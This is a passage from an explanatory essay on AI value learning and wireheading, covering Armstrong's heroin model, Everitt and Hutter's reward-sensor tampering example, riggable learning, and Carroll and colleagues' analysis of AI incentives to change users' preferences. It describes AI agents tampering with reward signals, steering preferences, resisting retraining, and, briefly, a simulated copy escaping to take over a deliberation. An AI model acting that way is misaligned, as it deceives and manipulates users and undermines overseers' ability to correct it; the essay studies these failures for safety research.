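The commenter's proposal seems sensible, and gives a good answer in Armstrong's story. The person avoids heroin when left alone, so they would presumably also resist having it forced on them if they could, and the AI should rate that branch lower. But the method works only if people know about X and can do something about it. A listener who hasn't noticed that a music service is narrowing their taste won't try to stop it, and the AI would treat this as indifference. The branches would then be tied, and even a tiny saving in the cost of supplying music would make the AI go ahead. The AI would also need a human model to decide whose efforts to trust, because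 a person who tries to avoid heroin today may try to obtain it after becoming addicted.

### The speed of light

The commenter thought that Armstrong's description of the problem was misleading. Nothing in the heroin model implies that the AI would make humans want something that will always be true without any effort from the AI, such as the speed of light exceeding 100 metres per second. But people will imagine this if you tell them that an AI manipulates preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

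Armstrong explained that he had originally framed the problem in terms of reward signals, with the AI estimating the size of a reward from how hard the person later worked for it. The commenter replied that such an AI would try to make people seek rewards, which isn't the same as making them easy to satisfy. Someone who wants light to travel faster than 100 metres per second is satisfied without doing anything. An addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI can provide, and so be harder to satisfy than before, but still work hard for every dose and often get it.

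The commenter also asked why seeking heroin should be evidence that having it is very good, rather than evidence that being without it is very bad. Armstrong conceded this was a good point, but he didn't see why the distinction between seeking and satisfaction mattered. If an AI replaces someone's difficult preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin, he said, it seems to have made the person's preferences easier to satisfy.

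He added that heroin was only a first step and that the AI would eventually wire-head the person. Once the person was addicted, the AI could ask whether their true reward function was r and offer heroin for the answer "yes". If it assumed that the person was rational and wouldn't lie about what they valued most for one short-lived dose, it would treat the answer as true. It could therefore obtain evidence for any r, presumably including one about the speed of light.

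The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a visible flaw, because r and r − 1,000 would remain indistinguishable. This seems right. A bribed "yes" could lead the AI to conclude that the person wants light to exceed 100 metres per second, but the AI wouldn't learn from it how a life with that want compares with the person's current life.

So the heroin model doesn't establish that a value learner will look for the preferences that are easiest to satisfy, but Armstrong's basic point still holds. An AI can treat preferences as fixed and still mistake the effects of its own actions for facts about what a person has wanted all along. If its scale also happens to rate those effects highly, the AI will bring them about. Leaving the scale to chance isn't safe, because the AI will have an incentive one way or the other unless the branches tie exactly. With a large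 enough penalty on the heroin branch, the AI might go to great lengths to stop someone from ever receiving heroin, even as a painkiller after surgery.

### Learning that an AI can push

In the heroin model, the AI knows how the person will respond before it acts. A value learner can also go wrong while it is still learning, if it can choose actions that lead it to a convenient conclusion.

The sandwich drone shows why this is hard to avoid. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that if the drone assigned equal probability to home and work, and rated plans by its present mixture of the two utility functions, phoning would have no benefit because neither destination would score higher than the other. For phoning to rate as worthwhile, the drone has to use the utility function it will have after the call.

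Now suppose that delivering to the office still earns 10, but delivering to the house is harder and earns 6, even when the person is there. Calling the person's mobile loses 1 point for the interruption, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7. The drone could instead call the office receptionist, who tells every caller that everyone is at work. A drone that knew the receptionist always says this would learn nothing from the call. But if its designers told it to accept whatever it hears on the phone, it would expect to score 9 by calling the receptionist, so it would choose that call and fly to an empty desk half the time.

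*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by asking whether the AI would benefit from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the AI's only job is to pick out handwritten 9s with humans correcting it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a mathematical condition that rules out this kind of pushing. A value reinforcement learner uses its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function instead of maximising the signal directly. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without some restriction, the agent still rates every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, because it can tamper with the evidence.

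Their example is a chess-playing agent with two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The true one, u₁, assigns −1 to losing, and the other, u₂, assigns +1. The agent gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ 1/3. It can lose on purpose and alter its reward sensor to read 1. Only u₂ would give a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would then be certain that u₂ is correct and that it had scored 1. That is higher than the 0 for a neutral position, so the agent loses and tampers with the sensor.

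Everitt and Hutter require that the agent's expected belief after an action be the same as its belief beforehand:

C(u) = Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)

Here C(u) is the probability that the agent currently assigns to utility function u, and B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(u | s, r) is the probability it will assign to u after that observation. The sum runs over all possible rewards. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action because of what it expects to learn. In their comparison, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look, and tampering is like holding up a picture of milk while you look.

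Losing and tampering would raise the expected probability of u₂ from 1/3 to 1, so the agent isn't allowed to do both. If it loses without tampering, its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. To enforce the condition, Everitt and Hutter use a stricter check that allows an action only if the agent's predicted rewards match those implied by its beliefs about utility. In a small simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor reported accurately. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences for later work.

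### Asking the right parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) distinguish two easily confused conditions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1, each according to its own reward function.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. For example, a child who wants to know which career to pursue, and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

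A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. In symbols, with μ for a possible environment and h for everything the agent has done and observed, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

| What the child believes about the parents | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
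| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the child expects an even chance of either career from both parents, so the choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the odds. But the parents may disagree, and then no fact about the world determines the correct career before the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only if the set of possible environments is large enough, and even then only for the agent's expectations.

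Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why preventing rigging isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still even, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

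An agent with a riggable process can do worse than this. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, even though asking the father is better by both reward functions. The agent may also choose not to learn. In one simulation on a small grid, the agent was one step from some money in one direction and one step from a stethoscope in the other. It knew both parents would say "doctor", but its reward function would stay half banker and half doctor until it asked, so it took the money without asking. It expected to score 4.9, but it scored −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have named.

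### A wrong human model can meet both conditions

The AI in the heroin model passes these tests but still forces heroin on the person. Once it knows how the person would respond in each case, it remains certain of U(++,−) whatever it does, so its expected beliefs don't depend on its action. The process is also uninfluenceable, because the person's dispositions are facts about the environment that fix the utility function before the AI acts.

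Both conditions keep an AI from choosing its actions to reach a convenient conclusion, but neither determines what it should conclude from evidence it hasn't manipulated. Suppose both parents recommend banking because they wrongly believe that bankers work short hours. The child can't manipulate their answer but still learns the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter's framework can use people's actions instead of rewards as evidence, but the designers must then specify the probability that someone with a given utility function would take each action. If they assume that only a person who values heroin would seek it, an agent that obeys the rule about expected beliefs will learn from an addict that heroin is valuable.

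Designers also can't easily plan to correct the human model later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI may be able to influence the modifications. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must define many things rigorously in advance. In the example of the child, these include what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. For the heroin AI, designers would have to specify which experiences reveal what a person wants and which overwrite it, because the AI can't work that out by watching what people do.

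## What happens when preferences are modelled as changing

Designers who can't rely on an AI to treat preferences as fixed could include preference changes in its model of the world. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does this to work out when an AI gains by changing what someone wants. It begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it lets down one version of Alice, and it may also affect which version it has to deal with. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, and Alice would end up truly satisfied.

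### One reward function for each preference state

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores every step. The dynamic-reward version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible preference states, each written θ
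- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in preference state θ gives to that step, with a separate function for each θ

The transition rule covers the person as well as the world, so an AI that plans with it can treat a change of taste like any other consequence of an action. For example, when the music service plays ambient loops for a day, both the date and the listener's taste change.

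The model can use any preference state to score any step, including steps taken while the person was in a different state. A sober woman can have firm views about how her friends should treat her when she is drunk, and different views once she is drunk. The model includes both sets of views but doesn't specify which should count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function.

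Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, to include beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person rates what the AI does. Informally, R_θ is the reward function that the best available learning technique would produce if someone applied it to the person in state θ. Such techniques pick up the person's weaknesses along with their values. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they doubt that anyone could recover a person's one true reward function, or that people necessarily have one.

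An ordinary decision process can model changing preferences by counting them as part of the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided how to score whole histories, an ordinary process whose states record the history has the same best policies. But the ordinary notation makes it easy to overlook that designers still have to make that decision. The most natural way to write the reward function would score each step by the preferences the person has at the time, much as Armstrong's U(++,−) did with heroin.

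### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's preferences change anyway, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing, π_noop. It produces each possible sequence of preference states with some probability, and another policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

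Here H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its score. A goal creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every optimal policy. If even one optimal policy lets the person's preferences develop as they would have anyway, there is no influence incentive.

By this definition, an AI can influence people by keeping them the same. If a teenager would have tired of a band by spring, an AI that keeps him a fan has influenced him. Side effects also count as influence. Suppose an AI runs a town's buses as cheaply as possible, and its best timetable drops the evening services, so residents gradually lose interest in going out. The AI has an influence incentive even though its score doesn't depend on what the residents like. Preference steering is narrower, since it covers only cases where the AI changes what people want because the change raises its score.

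The comparison also needs a sensible definition of doing nothing, which is sometimes hard to find. A news recommender that recommends nothing would show users a blank page. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the AI's actions as follows:

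| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, whereas the other Bob always wants to see them.

Suppose the AI's goal is the real-time objective, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at the start of that step:

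Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This is a moving-target objective applied step by step. Carroll and colleagues think it is the closest match to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Under this objective, the natural Bob scores the first influencing act at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores each later one at +100:

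| Steps in the plan | Always do nothing | Always influence | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | Influence |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | Influence |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better policy at any of these lengths. Over H steps, constant influence scores 100 × (H − 2) and doing nothing scores 10 × H, so influence is better from three steps onwards. If doing nothing scored 0, the two policies would tie at two steps. (A table in the paper's appendix lists the example as one where influence is optimal at every horizon, but under the real-time objective that can't be right for one or two steps.)

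In their appendix, Carroll and colleagues use the value of 10 again in a story about Diana, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores at −100 while tired and +100 once energised. Many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the states, actions and scores can distinguish the two cases.

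Someone could defend the real-time objective by arguing that Bob's scores are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for him, perhaps the natural Bob should have scored the first step low enough to outweigh everything he would later enjoy. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob would then be setting his score strategically, to suit the length of the AI's plan. The conspiracy theorist Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

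A bolder defender could accept the numbers and say the AI ought to convert Bob. That position assumes that scores can be added up over time and that Bob's scores before and after the conversion are on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

### When a long enough plan favours influence

Bob's case is one example of a more general result, which Carroll and colleagues call Theorem 1. It concerns a person who starts in preference state θ₀, with the world in state s₀, and whom the AI can move to another preference state, θ₁. Let s₁ be the state of the world just after the change. The long-run average reward of a policy π is

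r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (as h → ∞) of (1/h) × total real-time reward over h steps, starting from s and θ

Now compare the average after the change with the best average available without it. If there is a policy π and some positive number ε such that

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never cause the change, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

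The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to changing the person and then follows π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps and may score badly, but that loss happens only once, so its effect on the average shrinks as the plan gets longer. The advantage of having changed the person keeps growing, and over a long enough plan of h steps it exceeds εh. For long enough plans, then, no policy that leaves the person alone can be optimal.

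The music service shows how long this might take. If it earns g₀ a day with the listener's present taste and g₁ with the new one, and the single day spent changing the taste scores c, then the change is worthwhile when

c + g₁ × (H − 1) > g₀ × H, or H > (g₁ − c) / (g₁ − g₀)

With the earlier scores of 5 for live recordings, 9 for loops and 0 for the day of the change, H must exceed 2.25 days. If loops earned only 5.1 points a day, the service would need to plan for 52 days. If the listener also scored the day of the change at −1,000, the theorem would still apply, but the plan would have to cover more than 10,051 days, or about 27 years, and few companies plan that far ahead.

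Many reinforcement learning systems discount future rewards, but the theorem's totals are undiscounted. Suppose each day counts for 1% less than the day before. Over an unlimited future, leaving the taste alone is worth 5 / 0.01 = 500, and changing it is worth −1,000 + 0.99 × 5.1 / 0.01, or about −495. With discounting, a small lasting gain may never make up for a large initial loss.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, only two preference states, and deterministic outcomes for each action. The person's preferences change only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and they can never change back. Real people have more than two sets of preferences, and they relapse, recover and get bored. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing. Influencing him is still the best policy over three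 or more steps, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an influence incentive.

### What the theorem does not show

The abstract of Carroll (2024), a workshop version of the paper with the same title, refers to making our future preferences "easier to satisfy". The conference paper's introduction repeats this idea and attributes it to earlier work. Theorem 1 supports a weaker claim. It requires the new preference state to earn a higher average score and places no other condition on what the person comes to want.

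The new preferences could be more complicated than the old ones, and frustrated more often. Suppose a girl loves card games, and a tutoring AI can satisfy that love completely, for 5 points a day. After years of teaching, she would love number theory instead. She would then average 9 points a day out of a possible 20, because most of her attempted proofs would fail. Since 9 is more than 5, an AI that plans far enough ahead would choose to make her a mathematician, if the theorem's other conditions hold.

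Nor must the change affect how the person ranks the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the person always prefers the AI to do nothing:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original preference state | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced preference state | 25 | 20 |

As with Bob, doing nothing returns the person to the original state. Over three steps, never influencing the person scores 15. Influencing them twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI does this even though the person in either state would give 5 more points per step for being left alone. If the change were permanent, Theorem 1 would also apply, because the long-run average would rise from 5 to 25.

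Here, influence only makes the person score everything 20 points higher. They are easier to please in the sense that they give higher marks, but they want exactly what they wanted before. If we subtract 20 from both numbers in the bottom row, the two reward functions become identical and the incentive disappears. The commenter on *Heroin model* who subtracted 1,000 points from one branch of a utility function raised this same problem.

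So the theorem doesn't imply that an AI would choose wire-heading, or anything like it. The theorem covers only two preference states, so it can't be used to rank a craving for electrical current against love of number theory or contentment with the status quo. An AI that could choose among hundreds of preference states would presumably favour the one with the highest average score, and that score depends on how its designers measure satisfaction.

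### Letting the final self judge everything

The real-time objective at least gives the natural Bob a say in the first step. Under the final-reward objective, the preferences a person has at the end score the whole history:

Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

People often judge this way because they reasonably assume that they understand an experience better afterwards. But it is worse for Bob. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories once, the resulting Bob scores that step at +100, whereas the natural Bob gives +10 if the AI does nothing. The AI no longer loses anything on the first step, so influence is optimal even with a horizon of one.

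Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback, in which people read several answers and say which they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so a system could gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison is loose, partly because it assumes that the system can tell what state of mind the reader is in. The readers are also often paid annotators, in which case the direct incentive is to influence them rather than the chatbot's eventual users.

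### Short horizons and clickbait

Since a long horizon makes influence worthwhile in Theorem 1, an obvious remedy is to shorten it. The myopic objective does this completely by scoring only the current step, by the person's current preferences:

R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

A myopic AI leaves Bob alone in his natural state, because doing so scores +10 and the alternative scores −100. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him that way, because that scores +100 and the alternative scores −100.

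A myopic system can change someone who starts in their natural state, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a recommender that can serve ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more reward at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Suppose a trusting user gives 5 points to a news story and 8 to clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait gives only 1 point to anything from then on (the numbers are invented). A myopic system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten days it earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17 points, whereas news would have earned 50.

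The system has an influence incentive because its only optimal action changes the user. But it isn't steering the user's preferences, since it gains nothing from the disillusionment. It chose the clickbait for the immediate 8 points, without accounting for later effects.

In this case a longer horizon helps. If the recommender looks two steps ahead, news followed by clickbait scores 13 and clickbait followed by anything scores 9, so it serves news today. If it makes a new two-step plan every morning, it will serve news every day and never serve the clickbait it planned. But if the service ends after the second day, the recommender will serve clickbait on that day, because it has no later rewards to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

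A longer horizon may also make new kinds of influence possible. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one might do so over many steps. A designer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could therefore give the system an incentive to encourage addiction.

Influence can also be optimal only for plans of intermediate length. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is optimal for plans of between 6 and 15 steps. Shorter plans end before the gains make up for the initial loss, and longer ones include too many of the low or negative rewards that come later.

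They also construct a case in which the better policy alternates forever as the planning horizon grows. If the AI influences the person, it earns 1 point every step. Otherwise it earns a tiny amount in the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence therefore earns more at every odd horizon and less at every even one. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, whose condition isn't met because both policies have a long-run average of 1. Real systems are unlikely to behave like this, but the example rules out any general guarantee that influence incentives stabilise as plans get longer.

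It is also not always clear how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender predicted how long the user would keep watching during the whole session, and picked the video with the highest prediction. Each choice was myopic in form, but the prediction depended on what the user would watch next, and therefore on what the system would recommend next.

Suppose engineers deploy such a system, record what happens, retrain the predictor on the results and deploy it again. Each round of retraining measures how well the current policy does over a whole session, and the next deployment chooses the videos that did best. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, these rounds lead to the same policy that full reinforcement learning would find for the session. Real predictions are noisy, audiences change, and platforms filter and re-rank the results, so nobody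 knows how close real recommenders come to this. Still, a system's horizon depends on the quantity it predicts and how often engineers retrain it, as well as how many steps it plans.

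## Proposed repairs and what each gives up

Changing how far ahead an AI plans can't reliably remove its incentive to influence people's preferences, so most proposed repairs change which preferences it uses to score outcomes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the real-time, final-reward and myopic ones, and find that each either rewards some influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use.

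### Keeping the preferences people start with

The simplest repair is to score everything the AI does by the preferences the person has at the start, θ₀:

Σ R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Under a fixed-target objective, a system would get no reward for making Yudkowsky's programmer want iron atoms. Carroll and colleagues think this objective is close to a common training method, in which engineers first train a model of what people want, then train a system to maximise the score that model gives.

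Fixing the target leads to preference lock-in. If engineers fixed it when a girl was five, at thirty she would have a machine that supplied dinosaurs and ice cream and took no account of anything she had come to care about since. In a more realistic example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when engineers learn his preferences for a therapy chatbot. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

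Such an AI can have reasons to resist changes in what people want, even though later preferences don't enter its score. Sometimes the act that serves the old preferences also keeps them in place. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, and gives +100 for each step on which it shows him conspiracy theories. Ten such steps score 1,000 and also keep him a conspiracy theorist. If he recovers by chance, the AI converts him again, because the recovered Bob's −100 doesn't count. People may also care now about what they will want later, as a devout man may want to die devout. And people with new preferences may get in the AI's way, for instance by reprogramming it.

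Every year, designers could ask people what they want and reset the target. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is.

### The poet

An AI that aims to satisfy a fixed set of preferences can also cause people to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man they call Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike being one.

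Suppose the present Derek scores each year as a poet at +10 and each year of his current life at 0, but after becoming a poet he scores each year of poetry at −10. After 30 years of poetry, the AI has counted 300 points of success, while Derek would score those years at −300. The gap could be arbitrarily large, since nothing in the objective limits how much the later Derek may suffer.

The AI's best policy changes what Derek wants, so the goal creates an influence incentive. But this isn't preference steering, because his dislike of poetry adds nothing to the score. The AI would have acted the same way if he had come to love being a poet.

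A defender of fixed targets could reply that Derek's ambition was never about happiness, and that people do choose hard lives for the sake of something they value. That would be a good reply if Derek still thought his work was worth the misery, but he has turned against the life itself. After a few years, a friend who had urged him to write would presumably help him find another job, while the AI would go on encouraging him to write.

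### A defence of lock-in

EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth can no longer be changed. The LessWrong post *generalized wireheading* defends lock-in of this kind. It argues that a society aiming only for everyone to be satisfied with how things are has no objection to a future in which everyone wants to do nothing all day. Anyone who does object, according to the post, is judging that future by present values and should therefore want those values to keep determining the future.

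The post proposes locking in only values at a high enough level, so that less basic ones could still change. It also suggests that people's present values are generous enough that future people would mostly be satisfied too.

Several commenters disagreed. One thought that encouraging complexity and exploration would prevent the bad outcome without any lock-in. Another didn't want any single power to rule the whole future, whatever its values. A third pointed out that values have changed radically over the last thousand years, and hoped that future ethics would be far better than ours. The author replied that our society would upset past societies, and that we are glad of the change because we like our own values.

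A supporter then asked the critics to imagine that human values will alternate forever unless a powerful AI, the only thing that could stop the cycle, intervenes. People value freedom and well-being for a thousand years, then value slavery and enjoy hurting others for the next thousand. The supporter asked whether the critics would want the AI to let the cycle continue.

Few people would, so the example is good evidence that we don't welcome every change in values, but it doesn't show that present values are the ones to keep. A slave owner in 1750 could have made the same argument, and an AI that accepted it would have preserved slavery. The best answer in the post is that people in the past might have agreed with us if they had reflected more, just as we might condemn the meat industry if we did. But then the AI should aim for what people would want on reflection, which may differ greatly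 from what they want now. The post recommends idealised values of this kind, so it gives little support for an AI that freezes people's current preferences.

### Judging plans by the current estimate

The AI has to estimate whichever preferences designers choose as the target, and it will make mistakes. A commenter on *clarifying wireheading terminology* suggests that an AI should evaluate its plans with its current model of what is valuable.

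This model is like a box that takes in a description of the world and outputs a score. A reinforcement learner that cleans houses might predict the box's output and look for ways to increase it, such as opening the box and setting the output to the maximum. A planner that uses the box to judge possible futures has no reason to do this. When it considers a future in which the house is dirty and the box always reads maximum, it scores that future with its current box, which returns a low score.

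AI safety researchers sometimes call this the easy problem of wire-heading. In the hard problem, nobody has a program that computes what a person values. Designers have only the person, whom the AI can influence. If they count a plan as good when the person will approve of the result, the AI can gain by changing the person. If they instead judge plans by the AI's present estimate of what the person values, changing the person gains nothing, but the AI also has no reason to correct the estimate.

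Designers need an AI that aims at the thing being estimated rather than at the estimate. A traveller who wants to reach a village will welcome a better map, but one who wants to reach the spot marked on her present map won't care that the village is somewhere else. Dewey's value learner is closer to the first traveller, because it expects to learn which of its candidate utility functions is right. But designers still have to specify what counts as evidence, and the drone that phones an unreliable receptionist shows how that can go wrong.

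An AI may also resist correction. Armstrong points out that an agent needs some motivation to do anything, including learning, and that most values give it a reason to stop those values from being replaced. The problem is worse if the agent has to learn on the job, because its provisional values already guide what it does.

Suppose an AI manages Nora's savings and is sure that buying a house would be worth 10 to her and travelling would be worth 2. Engineers plan to retrain it on Friday, after which it would spend the money on travel. The AI therefore values accepting the retraining at 2 and avoiding it at 10. But if it thought there was a 50% chance that it had the two values reversed, either purchase would be worth 6 on average. If it also expected the retraining to reveal which was right, waiting until Friday would be worth 10. So a properly uncertain AI can have reason to accept correction,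 as long as it trusts the people correcting it.

This repair stops an AI from gaining by tampering with its own scoring, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should estimate what Nora wants today, what she will want in ten years, or something else.

### The preferences people would have had anyway

People's preferences change without any help from AI. One way to avoid lock-in is therefore to let the target move, but only as it would have moved if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues write this as

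Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

At each step, the AI works out how likely the person would have been to have each set of preferences by then, and averages the scores those preferences would give, weighted by their probabilities. Say a listener would have had a 60% chance of coming to love jazz within five years. He would score an evening of jazz at 9 if he loved it and 2 if he didn't. In year five, the evening scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, whatever he actually likes. Giving him a taste for ambient loops can't change any of these numbers, so the AI gains nothing by it.

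Carroll and colleagues put the work of Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) in this group. Farquhar and his co-authors propose path-specific objectives, which separate the causal routes by which an action can raise the score. Designers then leave out any route that runs through something the AI shouldn't use as a means, such as a person's preferences. A music service would get credit for playing a song the listener likes, but not for having made him like it.

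The AI can still change people by accident, and it may take less care to avoid it. The news reader gives clickbait 8 points until one piece disillusions him, and then gives everything 1 point. He would have stayed trusting if the AI had done nothing, so the AI scores clickbait at 8 every day and serves it for ten days, for a total of 80 points. The real reader would give those days 17. An AI that used his actual preferences and planned ten days ahead would have foreseen his disillusionment and served news until the last day. Derek isn't safe either, since he would have kept wanting to be a poet if the AI had left him alone.

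This target also excludes any growth that the AI itself makes possible. When an AI tutor introduces a girl to number theory, its score still depends on what she would have valued without the tutor. She would have stuck to card games and might have seen no value in a beautiful proof. This is a serious drawback for tutors and therapists, since people use them to change.

The AI also has to predict what a person would have been like without it. That may be easy for the first week, but it is probably impossible after the person has spent ten years with an AI assistant. And the preferences people would have had aren't necessarily good ones. Without the AI, a gambler might have become more addicted, and a listener might have picked up a craving for loops from a competing service.

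A stricter version of the repair requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. The AI chooses the policy with the highest real-time score among those that meet this condition. It can't wire-head anyone who wouldn't have been wire-headed anyway, and it can't turn a trusting reader cynical with clickbait.

But the rule may leave the AI very little else to do. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions, telling someone when the next train leaves could break the rule, much as Yudkowsky's rejected ban on modifying the programmer would have stopped the AI from talking to him. An AI doctor could cure a man's chronic pain only if his outlook stayed as gloomy as the pain would have made it. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

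### Idealised preferences

An AI could instead act on the preferences people would have under better conditions. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004). Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had longer to develop together, and would act on the wishes they would then share. Carroll and colleagues treat this as one way of choosing a privileged preference state, θ*, and scoring everything by it. More modest versions correct only for particular biases. If a dieter says she doesn't want a doughnut and then eats one, such an AI might trust what she said.

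One proposed repair is to have the AI satisfy the preferences a person would have after years of clear thinking, instead of her current ones. The AI then gains nothing by making a dieter crave doughnuts, because the craving doesn't change what she would have wanted after that thinking. This works only if the AI bases its estimate on the person as she was before it acted. If it uses the person she has become, it could alter her first. A woman whom an AI has made to crave electrical current, and to approve of the craving, might still approve of it no matter how much she learned.

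Most of the difficulty is in choosing the idealisation. Suppose a nun would leave her convent if she knew more about cosmology, but would become more devout if she had more time to pray. Both more knowledge and more time for contemplation sound like improvements. The AI can't learn which version of her to trust by watching her, because she is in neither situation. Carroll and colleagues note that people may aspire to states of mind they can never reach, and that taking these into account would require still more value judgements.

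Yudkowsky's own worry about the order in which people hear arguments applies here too. Requiring coherence limits the damage, since the AI acts only where the idealised wishes agree, but nobody knows how much they would agree on.

Coherent extrapolated volition would prevent wire-heading only if idealised people rejected it, and a hedonist may expect them to choose it. If they did, a supporter of the proposal could consistently say that wire-heading had been right all along, but people who want protection from it would need another safeguard. Derek could also fare just as badly as before if his idealised self thought poetry was worth a miserable life.

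The AI may be able to influence even idealised preferences. No computer could run an ideal deliberation of all humanity, so the AI would have to reason about how one would go. The ideal deliberators might decide to simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the AI that makes the same choices as the original. If the copy could escape and take over the deliberation, the original might choose a policy that leads the copy to do this, and the deliberators would then "want" something very easy to supply. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that the AI's decisions can affect its target even if it never manipulates a real person. A possible remedy is for the AI to ignore any effect its choices have on its estimate of what to value.

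### Letting every preference state object

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are the right ones. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if, by the standards of every preference state the person could reach, it does at least as well as doing nothing:

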